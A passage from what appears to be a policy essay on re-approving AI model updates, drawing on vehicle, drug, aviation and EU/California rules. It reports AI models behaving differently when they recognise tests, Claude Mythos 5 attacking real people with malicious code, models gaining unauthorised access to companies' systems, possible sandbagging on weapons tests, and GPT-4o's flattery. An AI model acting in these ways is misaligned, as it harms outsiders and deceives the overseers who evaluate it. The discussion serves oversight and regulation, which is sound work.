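| Ignores restrictions during testing | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Ignores restrictions in real use | 10% | 10% |

The evaluator would report that the update had more than halved the problem, but users would see no improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about a similar question, whether newer Claude models behaved better in one set of tests because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

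Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by getting malicious code into software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

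Re-testing is still useful when a model can recognise tests, because a failed test can reveal a real fault. But test recognition changes what a pass should allow a company to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. OpenAI already combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, according to *How we measure alignment* (2026). A regulator could let a company start the first stage of a release after passing a re-test, then require evidence from real use before the next stage.

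### Use before release

Staged release cannot protect against a model that is already in use inside the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

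According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company planned to use only internally.

Internal models can harm people outside the company. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told the reporter that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". For several kinds of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use. If that is right, a rule that applies only once a model is released does not cover the more dangerous stage.

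The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models once a provider places them on the market. According to CERRE, this means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but this rule doesn't extend to the models themselves. Research and development before release is exempt. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

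These limits are debatable. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might be essential to that product. And since the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its initial training, a provider's duties may cover internal use of a model that it later sells. They seem much less likely to cover a model that the provider never intends to sell.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use. The law's transparency reports depend on deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. But a large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The state therefore learns something about internal models, but it doesn't approve them or set the tests.

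Some developers run their own checks at this stage. Anthropic introduced 24 hours of alignment tests before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in agentic tools, according to *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a set of notes on the model's system card. These tests are useful, but a day is short, given that OpenAI needed a weekend of feedback from millions of users to recognise the flattery in GPT-4o.

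Permits for testing vehicles are a better precedent for regulating internal use of AI models than type approval is. Carmakers drive prototypes on public roads before approval, and governments can require separate permission for this. California, for instance, issues permits for testing automated vehicles. An AI rule could similarly begin when a company first gives a model real work, access to its own code or a connection to the internet. Rules triggered by sale miss internal use, but an earlier trigger would fix most of this problem. Build identifiers, update records and audits could work even better inside a company, where evaluators can see the model and the staff who use it.

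### What hosted models make easier

A developer can replace a hosted model for every user without waiting for anyone to install an update, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. This makes recalls easier, except for models whose weights anyone can download. But a bad update can also reach millions of people within hours, so the advantage depends on releasing updates in stages.

The developer can also give the old and new versions exactly the same inputs. This makes small changes much easier to detect. An evaluator might want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 10% to 11%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each version answers different questions, the evaluator needs about 11,600 questions per version. If both answer the same questions, and the outcome differs on 3% of them, the number is roughly:

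n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.03 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,900 questions

Fewer questions are enough to compare two versions of a model when both answer the same ones, because the difficulty of each question is the same for both. The evaluator can ignore questions that both versions get right or both get wrong and concentrate on the rest.

Carmakers can test new software by replaying recorded sensor data through it, much as AI developers can replay recorded conversations through a new model. But if the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recording no longer shows how the traffic would have reacted. Long conversations have the same problem, because a user who got a different first answer might have asked a different second question. Replay is therefore most reliable for single answers and least reliable for agents, whose early actions affect what happens later.

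Logs let a developer look for a fault after it occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case, from January 2026.

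Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A carmaker could hardly examine every journey its customers had made. But a complete archive helps only if the search finds the relevant transcripts, and a company may not be allowed to keep its customers' conversations.

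The discovery also affected Anthropic's judgement of newer models. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing its increased uncertainty after such incidents. Findings from a good log can therefore weaken the evidence behind an assessment even when the model hasn't changed.

### Starting with narrow uses or severe harms

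Regulators could begin with narrow uses of a model, such as hiring, or with a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, instead of everything it can do. This is the best reply to a sceptic who accepts all these advantages but objects that re-approval makes little sense without a purpose or a standard.

Some narrow uses clearly give a general-purpose system a specific purpose. In an example from CERRE, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. Under the AI Act, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has altered the general-purpose system. Evaluators can compare the tool's shortlists with those of competent recruiters and check whether it treats equally qualified applicants alike.

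The boundary is less clear if the company instead gives all its employees a general assistant. The recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' experience. At a university, teachers use it to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. CERRE considers it uncertain whether such uses are close enough to hiring or education to count as high-risk. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers and universities into providers of high-risk systems, but a high one would exclude many uses that influence real decisions.

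The narrow approach works for products that companies build for one job, but it leaves out much of what people do with general assistants. It also makes the company that built the product responsible for testing it, and that company needs version identifiers and notices from the model's developer to know when to test again.

A standard based on severe harms does not require a model to have a defined purpose. Anthropic, for example, uses separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second, partly because the model's weaknesses limited how well it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also checked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development work. A regulator could ask the same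 questions after every update, whatever customers use the model for.

A driving system has to be at least as good as a competent driver, whereas a general-purpose model passes a test of weapons risk if it cannot replace a weapons expert. Because the developer has to show that its model lacks this ability, a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would also pass. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

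The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on biology tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what result would have changed it.

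People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have a numerical estimate. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research. Regulators could reduce such disputes by deciding before the test what to measure, where to set the limit and how to treat uncertainty. This would give them a workable standard for a few grave dangers, though it would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o or the faults in Claude Code.

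### Medicines, aircraft and ordinary software

Medicines resemble general-purpose models in one way that cars do not. Doctors can often prescribe an approved drug for uses that the regulator never assessed, and rare side effects may emerge only after millions of people have taken it. Medicine regulators collect reports from doctors and patients for as long as the drug is on sale, and a similar system would suit AI harms that leave no trace in a log. But a drug's active ingredient stays the same, so there is little to learn from this system about weekly updates. Aviation regulators do assess changes to existing designs, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too much on an earlier approval. The US authorities certified it as a new version of a much older aircraft, and its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

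Ordinary software changes about as often as AI models, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes a test for substantial modifications similar to the one in the AI Act. Under draft Commission guidance, which CERRE describes, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The guidance includes examples of updates that do and don't qualify. AI regulators could copy that method, but the guidance covers only cybersecurity. Vehicle rules are a better starting point for update records and approvals because they deal with frequent software changes to products that can injure people even without a cyberattack.
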